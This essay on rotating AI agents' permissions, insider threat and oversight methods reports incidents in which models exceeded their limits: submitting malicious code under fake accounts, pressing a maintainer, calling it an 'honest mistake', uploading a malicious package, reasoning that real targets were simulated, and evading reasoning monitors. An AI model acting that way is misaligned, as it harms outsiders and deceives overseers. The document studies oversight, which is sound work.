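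Address randomisation hinders attackers far more than legitimate users, since an attacker may have to search thousands of memory positions while legitimate users do nothing extra. Changing access to the shop's payroll system also hinders an attacker more than it hinders the agent. In the earlier example, changing the role name after every try nearly doubled the attacker's average search, and refunds were unaffected because none needed payroll access. The main limit on such changes is the staff time they take.

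Changing the payment permission disrupts a fraudulent refund at most about as much as an honest one, since both need the same call and are refused in the same way. It may disrupt the fraudulent refund less, because the agent can choose when to send it.

Honest refunds also greatly outnumber fraudulent ones in most shops. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 honest refunds and one fraudulent one, all arriving at random times, and payments are available 80% of the time. About 200 honest refunds would be refused at the first attempt, while the fraudulent one would have a one-in-five chance of being refused. Counting only first refusals, the expected ratio of fraudulent to honest refunds refused is 0.2/200, or 0.001. If the agent recovered from 38% of the refusals, the average recovery rate for permanent failures in ToolMaze, about 124 honest customers would still be waiting for their money.

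## What changing permissions costs operators

A refusal that costs an agent a cent or two can cost the operator much more in staff time. In the earlier example, where payments were available 80% of the time, about 124 of every 1,000 honest customers still had to wait for their money. If each writes once to ask about the delay and a clerk spends five minutes replying, the shop pays for more than ten hours of work, or $310 at $30 an hour. Staff also have to write the changing rules, test them, fix the faulty ones and work out which refusals matter.

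### Broken dependencies

Burdens like these may explain why so few organisations use MTD. *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection*, a 2016 paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, observed that more than ten years of research had produced few widely used defences apart from address randomisation. It suggests that this may be because the other defences break things users and administrators depend on, so the extra security isn't worth the inconvenience. For example, a machine's open connections can fail if its network address changes unexpectedly.

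The paper's method is to draw a graph of what users, administrators and attackers each need to do to reach their goals. Every step has a cost d, up to a maximum m, which can include delays, crashes and support requests. To combine the steps along a path, the method turns each cost into a number p that works like a probability of success:

p = (m − d) / m

path cost = m × (1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

If m is 10, two steps that cost 5 each make a path that costs 7.5. The best defence greatly raises the cost of the attacker's lowest-cost path and barely raises the cost of users' paths. Address randomisation comes close, with an estimated overhead for users of less than 1%. Rotating the payment permission does not, because it adds the same cost to honest and fraudulent refunds.

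In *Analysis of Concurrent Moving Target Defenses*, Connell, Pham and Philip (2018) ran two defences together on a test network. One switched a web server at random between three programs, only one of which had the flaw the attacker was looking for. The other changed the server's network address. Each change briefly interrupts the service for everyone, so frequent changes make it less available. If each change takes three seconds, for instance, the service is down about 0.5% of the time when changes happen every ten minutes and about 5% when they happen every minute.

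Connell and colleagues also had to prevent the two defences from acting at the same time, because changing the server's address during a restart could keep it from coming back up. They expected their scheme to disrupt applications that need a stable connection, and thought it better suited to those that handle each request separately. Changing an agent's permissions during a refund would also be disruptive, because the steps of a refund depend on each other.

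In *Automated Effectiveness Evaluation of Moving Target Defenses*, Taylor, Zaffarano and colleagues (2016) measured how much a defence disrupted an organisation's own work separately from how well it protected against an attack, and found that two network defences differed in both. Anyone deploying changing permissions for AI agents would need both measurements too, since a policy that refuses every request blocks all legitimate requests as well as all attacks.

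### Cloudflare's change to database permissions

A permission change can also break software that has no obvious connection to it. Cloudflare (2025), whose network delivers and protects web traffic for other companies, described how this caused its worst outage since 2019. The chain of failure on 18 November 2025 was as follows:

1. Database users had implicit access to some underlying tables. At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change that made this access explicit, so that the database could apply limits and permissions to each user more precisely.
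2. As a result, the database also included those tables when users asked it for a list of columns.
3. A program used such a list to build a file for Cloudflare's bot detection system. Its query didn't specify which database it meant, so it now returned duplicates, and the file doubled in size.
4. The network distributed the file to all its machines. The software that handles traffic could accept at most 200 entries, and normally needed about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed.
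5. Visitors to many customers' websites saw error pages.

The change reached the database servers gradually, and the program built a new file every five minutes. The file was good or bad depending on which server answered the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, happened to fail too. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working by 17:06.

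The outage also stopped most people who tried to log in through Access, Cloudflare's access control product. Changes to the product's settings either failed or spread very slowly. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Global Outage Traced to Internal Database Change* (2025), Cloudflare's own staff could not get into their internal dashboard.

The change didn't take away anyone's access or let anyone read data that had been off limits, so a review of who could read what would probably have found nothing wrong. The program that failed had relied on a side effect of the old permissions. Something similar could happen in the shop if a sales report used the refund agent's account to read orders. The report would fail whenever rotation withdrew that permission, then work again an hour later, perhaps before anyone found the cause.

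Changing permissions more often creates more opportunities for a fault, although one outage doesn't show how often such changes go wrong. Suppose each change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then about 4% with daily changes and 58% with hourly changes. The risk is lower if the operator reuses versions that have worked before, although other software may have changed in the meantime.

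Policies need maintenance even when nobody is mutating them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools from the rest of a system, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. If the shop rotates between eight versions of a policy, its staff have to make sure each new tool works under all eight.

### What a program can check in advance

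Staff can catch some faults by checking a policy before it takes effect, but there is a mathematical limit to what these checks can prove. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models access control as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read the file.

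A command "leaks" a right if it adds the right to a cell that did not contain it. Some leaks are legitimate, such as when an owner shares a file, so an analyst first removes trusted subjects from the table. The system is safe for a right if no sequence of commands by the remaining subjects can leak it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can correctly decide safety for every system of this kind.

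Their proof shows that an access system can simulate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and a right that the subject holds over itself represents the cell's symbol. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. Another right marks the machine's state and position. Each step of the machine becomes a command that changes these rights, and a command can create a new subject when the machine needs more tape. The system leaks a particular right exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict whether that will happen for every Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide safety for every access system.

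Restricted systems are easier to check. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, but called such systems unrealistic. Such a system cannot, for example, create a file and record its owner in a single command. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof of how hard these systems are to check, and offered a correction. Safety is also decidable for systems that cannot create new subjects or objects, but the time needed probably grows exponentially with their size. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes a more practical system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976. Its safety can be checked in time proportional to its size.

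The most important question for the shop is whether agents can change permissions themselves. If only staff can edit the rotation schedule, they can check each entry separately. If the refund agent can create helper agents and pass permissions to them, the system has the kind of command that makes the general problem undecidable. The shop might still prove its own system safe, but no method is certain to work.

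*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language designed so that a program can always determine which requests a policy permits. Cedar denies a request unless a rule permits it, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it. To compare two versions of a policy, a tool translates them into a logical formula. A solver then either finds a request that only one version permits or proves that the versions are equivalent.

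In one test, Cutler and colleagues rewrote the rules of a to-do list app in which interns could not create lists. Using a solver, they found that the new rules also stopped an intern from seeing the lists he already owned. Translating and solving each such question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. At that speed, the shop could check all 1,024 versions of a rule with ten optional conditions in about 77 seconds.

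This kind of check can prove that a mutated rule never permits a request that the original refused. It would catch the problem in Balogun and Takabi's printed algorithm, which could create rules without the original conditions. It is less useful for finding lockouts, because almost any added condition excludes some conceivable request. To find out whether a physician in paediatrics needs the record, staff need data about actual users, which f-usability is meant to summarise.

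Mistakes in the rules can also weaken a policy without anyone noticing. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar skips any rule that causes an error while it evaluates a request. A payment may then go through if the mutated rule that should forbid it depends on an attribute the request lacks. Cedar's validator finds most such errors in advance if staff have described the structure of their data.

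A solver would probably not have prevented Cloudflare's outage. It could have shown that users would see more columns, but the engineers intended that. To find the fault, they would have had to run the file-building program under the new permissions.

### Innocent refusals among 1,000 agents

Frequent changes also make refusals less useful as a warning of misuse. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each make 200 calls a day. Across all of them, ordinary mistakes cause two refusals a day and misuse causes five. If each policy change interrupts 200 agents in the middle of a task and causes one innocent refusal for each, then one change a day adds 200 refusals to those seven, even though it affects only one call in 1,000.

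| | No changes | One change a day | One change an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent refusals a day | 2 | 202 | 4,802 |
| Refusals caused by misuse | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Share caused by misuse | 71% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Time to review all, at 5 minutes each | 35 minutes | 17 hours | 400 hours |

The company could make the daily change at night, when fewer agents are busy. It could also have software ignore refused requests for permissions that the latest change withdrew. That would remove most of the false alarms, but it would also hide an agent deliberately testing those permissions.

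The assumption of one innocent refusal per 1,000 calls may be optimistic. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that when a language model sorted tools into categories, it wrongly blocked 4% of the tools that a ban did not cover. Refusals can be common even without rotation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check on its coding agent blocked something in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check works without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

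Rotation also makes unusual behaviour harder to recognise. Suppose the shop's agents normally make 40 payments an hour. If customers arrive independently, the standard deviation is about 6.3. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 59 payments, so in a typical hour an agent could add about 18 fraudulent payments unnoticed.

Now suppose payments are available only every other hour. The agents make none in one hour and catch up with 80 in the next. The average is still 40, but the standard deviation rises to about 40, and the same kind of alarm goes off only at about 161 payments in an hour. During an hour with 80 legitimate payments, an agent could add about 80 fraudulent ones without setting it off.

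The shop can fix this by giving the detector the schedule, so that it compares hours with payments only to other hours with payments. This becomes harder as the schedule gets more complicated. If ten permissions switch on and off independently, there are 1,024 combinations, and with hourly changes each comes up only eight or nine times a year on average. If the agents behave differently under each combination, the detector has very little history to learn from for each one.

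### What forced password changes achieved

Forced password changes are the best-studied example of changing access on a fixed schedule. For decades, organisations made people choose a new password every few months, hoping to shut out anyone who had learned the old one. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) tested whether this worked at the University of North Carolina, where passwords expired every three months.

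The researchers obtained 51,141 passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, all hashed (scrambled by a one-way calculation). They recovered about 31,000 and studied the 7,752 accounts for which they knew at least one password that the user had later replaced. For each account, they took an old password and tried to find a later one by making small changes, such as replacing "1" with "2" or "!" with "@", or moving digits from the end to the beginning. A program learned from four fifths of the accounts which changes to try first, and the researchers tested it on the remaining fifth.

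When the program could test guesses on the attacker's own computer, it found the later password for 41% of accounts, in less than three seconds each on average. That figure rose to 63% among users who had made such small changes before. On a live login page, which allows only a few guesses, an attacker could break into 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average.

The sample excluded accounts for which the researchers had recovered no usable password, and those users may have chosen better passwords. Even if the method had failed on all of those accounts, it would still have worked on about 31% of the original 10,374 accounts. Zhang and colleagues suggested abolishing password expiry, perhaps in return for requiring stronger passwords.

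The US government's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (NIST, 2025) now prohibit services from making users change their passwords periodically, but require a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

This precedent doesn't apply to the agent's own credentials. People choose similar passwords because they have to remember them, but software can store a new random token every hour, and a thief can't use the old token to guess the new one. Regular credential rotation is therefore much more useful for agents than it was for people, although it doesn't restrict the agent that receives the new token.

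The precedent is more relevant to the staff who manage the agent. If they have to handle permission changes every day, they may also look for the easiest way to comply.

### Approving requests out of habit

When rotation blocks a legitimate refund, the agent could ask a staff member for an exception. This would help the customer, but staff would have to review requests carefully to stop fraudulent ones. Data from coding agents suggest that many reviewers don't review requests carefully.

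According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default.

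Many users avoid permission requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed some shell commands, which control the computer directly. Some of these rules allowed every command, and many others allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

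*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports it studied. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Refusing requests can also seem pointless. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several, but the agent continued in another way. The practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit.

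Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of those seven. Another group first set rules to allow, ask about or forbid each type of action. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of those that went beyond the task. The comparison is imperfect, because this group saw such a request only if they had chosen "ask". Some of the actions beyond the task were also fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

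Which actions require approval also matters. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated reviewers who became more likely to approve with each request. When only amounts and new payees could trigger an approval request, 31% of attacks succeeded, mostly through actions that the policy allowed without approval. In another test, an attacker could split a large payment into small ones that needed no approval, unless the system also limited the total.

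NIST's login guidelines address a similar problem. Attackers who know a password can send the account's owner repeated login requests until the owner approves one to make the requests stop. The guidelines therefore no longer let users approve a login just by comparing two codes and tapping. Users must transfer a code from one device to the other. The shop could require a similar step for each exception, but this would take more staff time and would not show whether the refund was honest.

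Suppose the rotation makes payments unavailable 20% of the time, and staff can approve exceptions. If staff refuse only 5% of fraudulent requests, as the testers did after 50 prompts, the rotation stops just 1% of fraudulent refunds that arrive at random times. If the shop allowed no exceptions, the rotation would stop 20% of them at the first attempt.

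## Human insiders, AI agents and what operators can see inside the agent

Staff who review an agent's request for an exception have to judge whether the payment is honest, and the request may not show it. Employers have the same difficulty with people who misuse access their jobs require, a problem known in computer security as the insider threat.

### Insider threat as a gap between policies

*We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2008) defines the insider threat by comparing what an organisation intends with what its systems allow. In the paper's example, Yasmin may read medical records in order to treat patients. If she reads them to sell the information to insurance companies, she breaks the policy, but the computer permits it because it can check which account opened a record but not why.

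The paper uses a hierarchy of four policy levels that Carlson had developed earlier. The last column applies it to the shop.

| Level | What it covers | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal Oracle | Who may do what to which object, and for what purpose | The agent may refund customers who are owed money |
| Feasible Policy | The part that a computer can enforce, which leaves out purpose | Possible rules about roles, amounts, cards and complaints |
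| Configured Policy | The rules that staff have set up | Refund up to the order's price while a complaint is open |
| Instantiated Oracle | Everything that is possible in practice, including through software flaws | Any payment that gets past the gate, even because of a bug |

An insider threat exists wherever someone has more privileges at a lower level than at a higher one. Bishop and colleagues focus on two kinds of abuse. In the first, an insider uses granted access for a purpose the organisation forbids, as Yasmin does when she sells records. In the second, an insider exploits a software flaw to gain access that the configured rules deny.

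The definition depends on privileges and purposes, so it applies to an authorised agent with little change. A refund agent that pays a fraudulent claim through the real payment tool is in Yasmin's position. Bishop and colleagues also treat being an insider as a matter of degree, so the refund agent is much more of an insider for payments than for payroll. They add that denying insiders the access their jobs require amounts to a denial-of-service attack. The main objection to grant rotation is that it can deny agents access in the same way.

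In the hierarchy, each mutated rule is a new configured policy. None of these policies can check purpose directly, so mutation alone doesn't close the gap.

Categories of human insiders fit agents less well. Sinclair and Smith, in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, distinguish insiders who intend harm, insiders who put their own benefit first when they get the chance, and insiders who do harm by accident. An agent that misplaces a decimal point belongs in the third group. A hijacked agent is more like an employee in Bishop and colleagues' paper who unknowingly visits a malicious website, which lets someone else take over his account.

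Sinclair and Smith also describe employees who break rules to get their work done. One medical practitioner pasted patients' images into PowerPoint and emailed them to an outside colleague for a second opinion, because the approved software offered no efficient way to do it. Sinclair and Smith say that staff with too few privileges may start sharing passwords, which leaves the organisation with less control. Several AI incidents in 2026 resemble this rule-breaking more than theft or revenge.

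### Hidden intent as a reason to create uncertainty

The case for using MTD against insiders can be set out in four steps:

1. An employer cannot observe what an insider intends.
2. Access rules therefore cannot separate honest from dishonest uses of the same permission.
3. A dishonest insider still has to plan, and planning depends on knowledge of the organisation's rules and schedules.
4. By changing those rules, the employer can disrupt the plan without knowing who is dishonest.

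Bishop and colleagues support the first two steps, though they do not discuss MTD. The third step is close to Balogun and Takabi's argument that insiders are dangerous because they know so much. This step fails when the harm needs only a permission the insider already holds.

For AI agents, the first step is also doubtful. Operators can read the text an agent writes while reasoning, measure the activity inside the model, control what it remembers, and run it again from a saved point under changed conditions. This is roughly like reading an employee's thoughts, erasing what she has learned, and returning her to an earlier moment to see whether she would do the same thing again, which no employer can do.

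Investigations of agents that attacked outsiders during security tests provide some of the most detailed evidence on how well these methods work.

### The July 2026 test incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI then reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43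 runs went beyond the exercise.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. After trying permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 concluded that the target system got software from the code-sharing site GitHub, and chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called this an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never approved it, and AISI found no real-world harm.

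AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so the agent did not have to break out of containment. In Bishop and colleagues' terms, the configured policy allowed the agent to reach GitHub, but the ideal policy did not allow it to attack a stranger there.

The instructions for some of the exercises also mistakenly ruled out the network that the agent needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. Grant rotation could provoke the same behaviour, since it also withholds permissions that tasks need.

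Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was at first uncertain about "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". In October AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the incident.

### Reading the reasoning text

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. This text becomes part of the input for what the model writes next, so it can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. AISI's full account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), calls the analysis of this text crucial to understanding the incident. The analysis showed, for example, that Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

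Operators can also use reasoning text to distinguish between agents that behave alike. In a later set of simulated exercises, several models stopped short of an attack. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside its task, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to register an account. An operator who saw only that neither model attacked would miss this difference, and Mythos 5 might well attack once the obstacle was gone.

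But the reasoning text often doesn't mention harm. AISI reran the July incident with several models. Of the runs in which a model went on attacking, only 11% to 57%, depending on the model, contained reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A monitor that searched for such reasoning would therefore have missed at least 43% of each model's attacks.

An agent's reasoning can also misstate why it acts. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents separate from AISI's. In one, Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The agent uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the agent kept describing the real internet as a simulation.

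To test this explanation, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result that the agent had received from its tools, one at a time and without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent's reasoning had clearly treated the results as real for about 1% of its actions, treated them as part of a simulation for 72%, and ignored whether they were real for 27%. The model could recognise the evidence, but during the task it interpreted the same evidence in the way that let it continue.

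AISI found a similar bias. It listed 15 invalid arguments that models made about whether the GitHub maintainer was simulated, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" and suspects that training may have favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task, but it didn't have enough information about the training to confirm this.

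Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads reasoning text after a run has ended. It would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated, but it caught the other incidents. Monitors that can block an agent's actions during a run caught the behaviour reliably.

Training that rewards acceptable-looking reasoning can make the problem worse, because a model may learn to write such reasoning whatever it does. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed errors in how it had trained and monitored an earlier model, Mythos Preview. One error exposed the model's reasoning text to the scoring code in about 8% of training episodes.

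### Asking the agent

An operator can also interrupt an agent and ask what it is doing. AISI tested whether the answers match the agent's behaviour. Its researchers took the record of the July run up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and condensed it into a summary, as the agent's software does when a conversation grows too long. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then either let the model continue or asked it a question. Another program simulated the tool results, so nothing reached the real internet.

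Once there were about four additions, Mythos 5 said in most of its answers that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it continued the task with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Other models showed the same mismatch. Six of the seven that AISI compared often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

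Anthropic found that in the PyPI incident, too, Mythos 5's answers depended on how and when it was asked. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. Soon after it decided to upload the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, even though there was more evidence by then that the internet was real.

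These results make an interview a poor way to screen an agent. If the shop asks its refund agent whether it would pay a customer who is owed nothing, the agent may answer correctly and still make the payment during a long task. People also say one thing and do another, but an employee usually remembers both, while the copy of the agent doing the task has no record of what another copy said in a separate conversation.

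### Measuring activity inside the model

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also measure its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. A probe is a small program that looks for a pattern in these numbers, such as one that usually accompanies false statements. In principle, a probe could reveal something the model never writes down.

Anthropic used two related tools to examine the PyPI incident. The template lens compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a particular word in a large collection of text. If the activation resembles those that usually come before "perhaps", the model may be representing uncertainty even if it doesn't express any in its output. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into descriptions in ordinary language.

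The template lens showed slightly more uncertainty than expected when Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated. It picked up words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in those sentences, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation in 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description suggested that the environment was real.

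Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. An autoencoder can invent things, and the template lens gives only a score for a single word. Even an accurate description can be ambiguous. For some answers in which Mythos 5 argued that the environment was simulated, the autoencoder described the model as "building a justification for continuing". That could reveal a hidden motive or simply describe the argument in the answer.

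The signals would also miss most cases if a deployer used them as an alarm. In another of the four incidents, an unreleased Anthropic research model broke into the systems of outside companies. When asked, it often said it would not proceed against real targets, but in 210 of those answers it carried on with its task anyway. The autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalisation in only 10 of the 210. It gave no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, so the signal may indicate rationalisation when it appears, but its absence is weak evidence that the model is not rationalising.

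### Controlling what the agent remembers

Mutation is meant to make an attacker's knowledge out of date. With an AI agent, the deployer can often remove the knowledge instead. An agent has only the information it learned in training, what its software includes in the next request, and what it can look up. The shop could start every refund with an empty conversation and no notes from earlier refunds. An agent that had worked out the permission schedule, or which tools were decoys, would then have to work it out again.

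Erasing an agent's memory can slow its search as much as changing the rule. In the payroll example, with 20 possible role names, changing the name after every try raised the agent's average search from 10.5 tries to 20. If the shop instead keeps the name and erases the agent's memory after every try, an agent that guesses at random has a one-in-20 chance each time, so it also needs 20 tries on average. The shop doesn't have to write or test any new rules, and erasing the memory doesn't cause the gate to refuse legitimate requests.

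Unlike mutation, erasure can also stop an agent from carrying data from one task to the next. If the shop deletes the agent's notes when each refund ends, the agent can no longer save customers' addresses during one refund and email them during another. It would have to do both within a single refund, which a rule like Muruaga's can block. The shop should still keep its own log where the agent cannot read it, so that investigators have the evidence.

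Like restarting the agent, the method can leave information in order records or other storage, and it doesn't remove any aim that came from training. A new copy can also rediscover its current permissions for about a cent. The method can also disrupt honest work that needs memory, such as processing a refund after a three-day wait for a courier's reply.

Summarizing an agent's memory can preserve a mistake or remove one. In the July run, the automatic summary misleadingly described real people as simulated, using words such as "persona", and the agent started from that description each time it continued from the summary. AISI had to replace the wording before its experiments could test anything else. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 almost never acknowledged real-world impact between the first and second summaries, but did so in about 40% of its answers just after the second. The summaries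 may have influenced this change more than new evidence did.

Adding a memory can help too, though the effect fades quickly. Anthropic inserted a message into the PyPI record reminding Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task.

| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The agent's own recent actions seem to have outweighed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A deployer that relies on standing instructions might do better to repeat them before each risky action, but even then the agent continued in one run in ten. A gate that blocks the action does not depend on the agent paying attention to its instructions.

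### Running the agent again

An investigator studying a human insider has one history to work from. With an agent, an operator can save the conversation at some point, change one fact and let the model continue. Because a model's output varies, the operator runs both the original and the changed version many times and counts how often the agent takes the same action in each. If the counts differ, the fact probably influenced the action.

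Rerunning an agent can show that a single run was misleading. Near the end of its incident, Anthropic's research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking. Anthropic reran the model from that point and found that this apparent good judgement was lucky, because the model backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. The real name had some effect, since the model never backed down in that window when an invented name replaced it. The model always did so when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning to the effect that the target was real.

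In reruns, what Mythos 5 said in its reasoning did not reliably show what drove its actions. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the point where the model had committed to uploading the package. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning noted this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model kept acting outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. It abandoned the original route only when a message stated outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of runs.

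Opus 4.7's problem had a different cause. The model correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because a fictional company in the exercise had the same name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. A clearer statement of scope would therefore help more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

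The research model had begun searching for other targets after the machine it was supposed to attack shut down on a timer. In one of these experiments, Anthropic reran it with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if a fault made it impossible to complete. The model gave up within four turns in every run that started from the point where the machine shut down. In runs that started later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of cases. A deployer that withdraws permissions during a task should give its agent a similar way to stop. The refund agent, for example, could hand the customer's case to a clerk.

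Testers can use the same approach before a model's release. In one evaluation, UK AISI gives a model a record in which the model has already begun to sabotage safety research, and observes what the model does next. In an earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI company, a position much like a human insider's. They found no confirmed sabotage.

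A rerun only imitates the original situation. Another model usually has to invent the results of the agent's tool calls, and an unrealistic result may change how the agent behaves. The agent may also be more likely to continue harmful actions that are already in the record, so the count can overstate how often it would start them. The shop would need a convincing copy of its payment system to learn much from rerunning a suspicious refund.

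### What each party can see

Most of these results came from developers or from a government institute with special access. In its large set of simulated exercises, even AISI had the full reasoning text for only one of each model's six runs per scenario with Mythos 5 and Opus 5. The other five runs had summarised reasoning, and AISI used only the full text to analyse the models' reasoning. An ordinary deployer typically sees less. The table shows a common arrangement for a hosted model, though products and contracts differ.

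| | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Full text | Often a summary, sometimes nothing | Only what the deployer displays |
| Activations | Yes | No | No |
| The agent's memory | Partly, through features it offers | Yes, through its own software | Perhaps their own conversation |
| Reruns | Yes, including edits to the reasoning | From saved conversations, usually without edits to hidden reasoning | Can only ask again |
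| Tool calls and their results | Depends on the contract | Yes | Usually only the outcome |
| Facts about the case, such as deliveries | Only what the agent receives | The shop's own records | What happened to them |

A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can read the full reasoning and measure activations, but it needs the staff and tools to interpret them. With a hosted model, no single party has all the information. Only the developer can look inside the model, but it doesn't know whether the kettle arrived. The shop may know, and the customer does, but she may be the one committing the fraud.

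A deployer that uses a hosted model can see the agent's intent only slightly better than an employer can see an employee's. But the third step of the argument for moving target defense still fails for any permission the agent already holds. The deployer's real advantages over an employer are that it can clear the agent's memory and repeat a run.

### Models that recognise a test

The developer and the deployer can learn about a model by testing it before it does harm, provided it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

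| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as intended). This possibility came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, and AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

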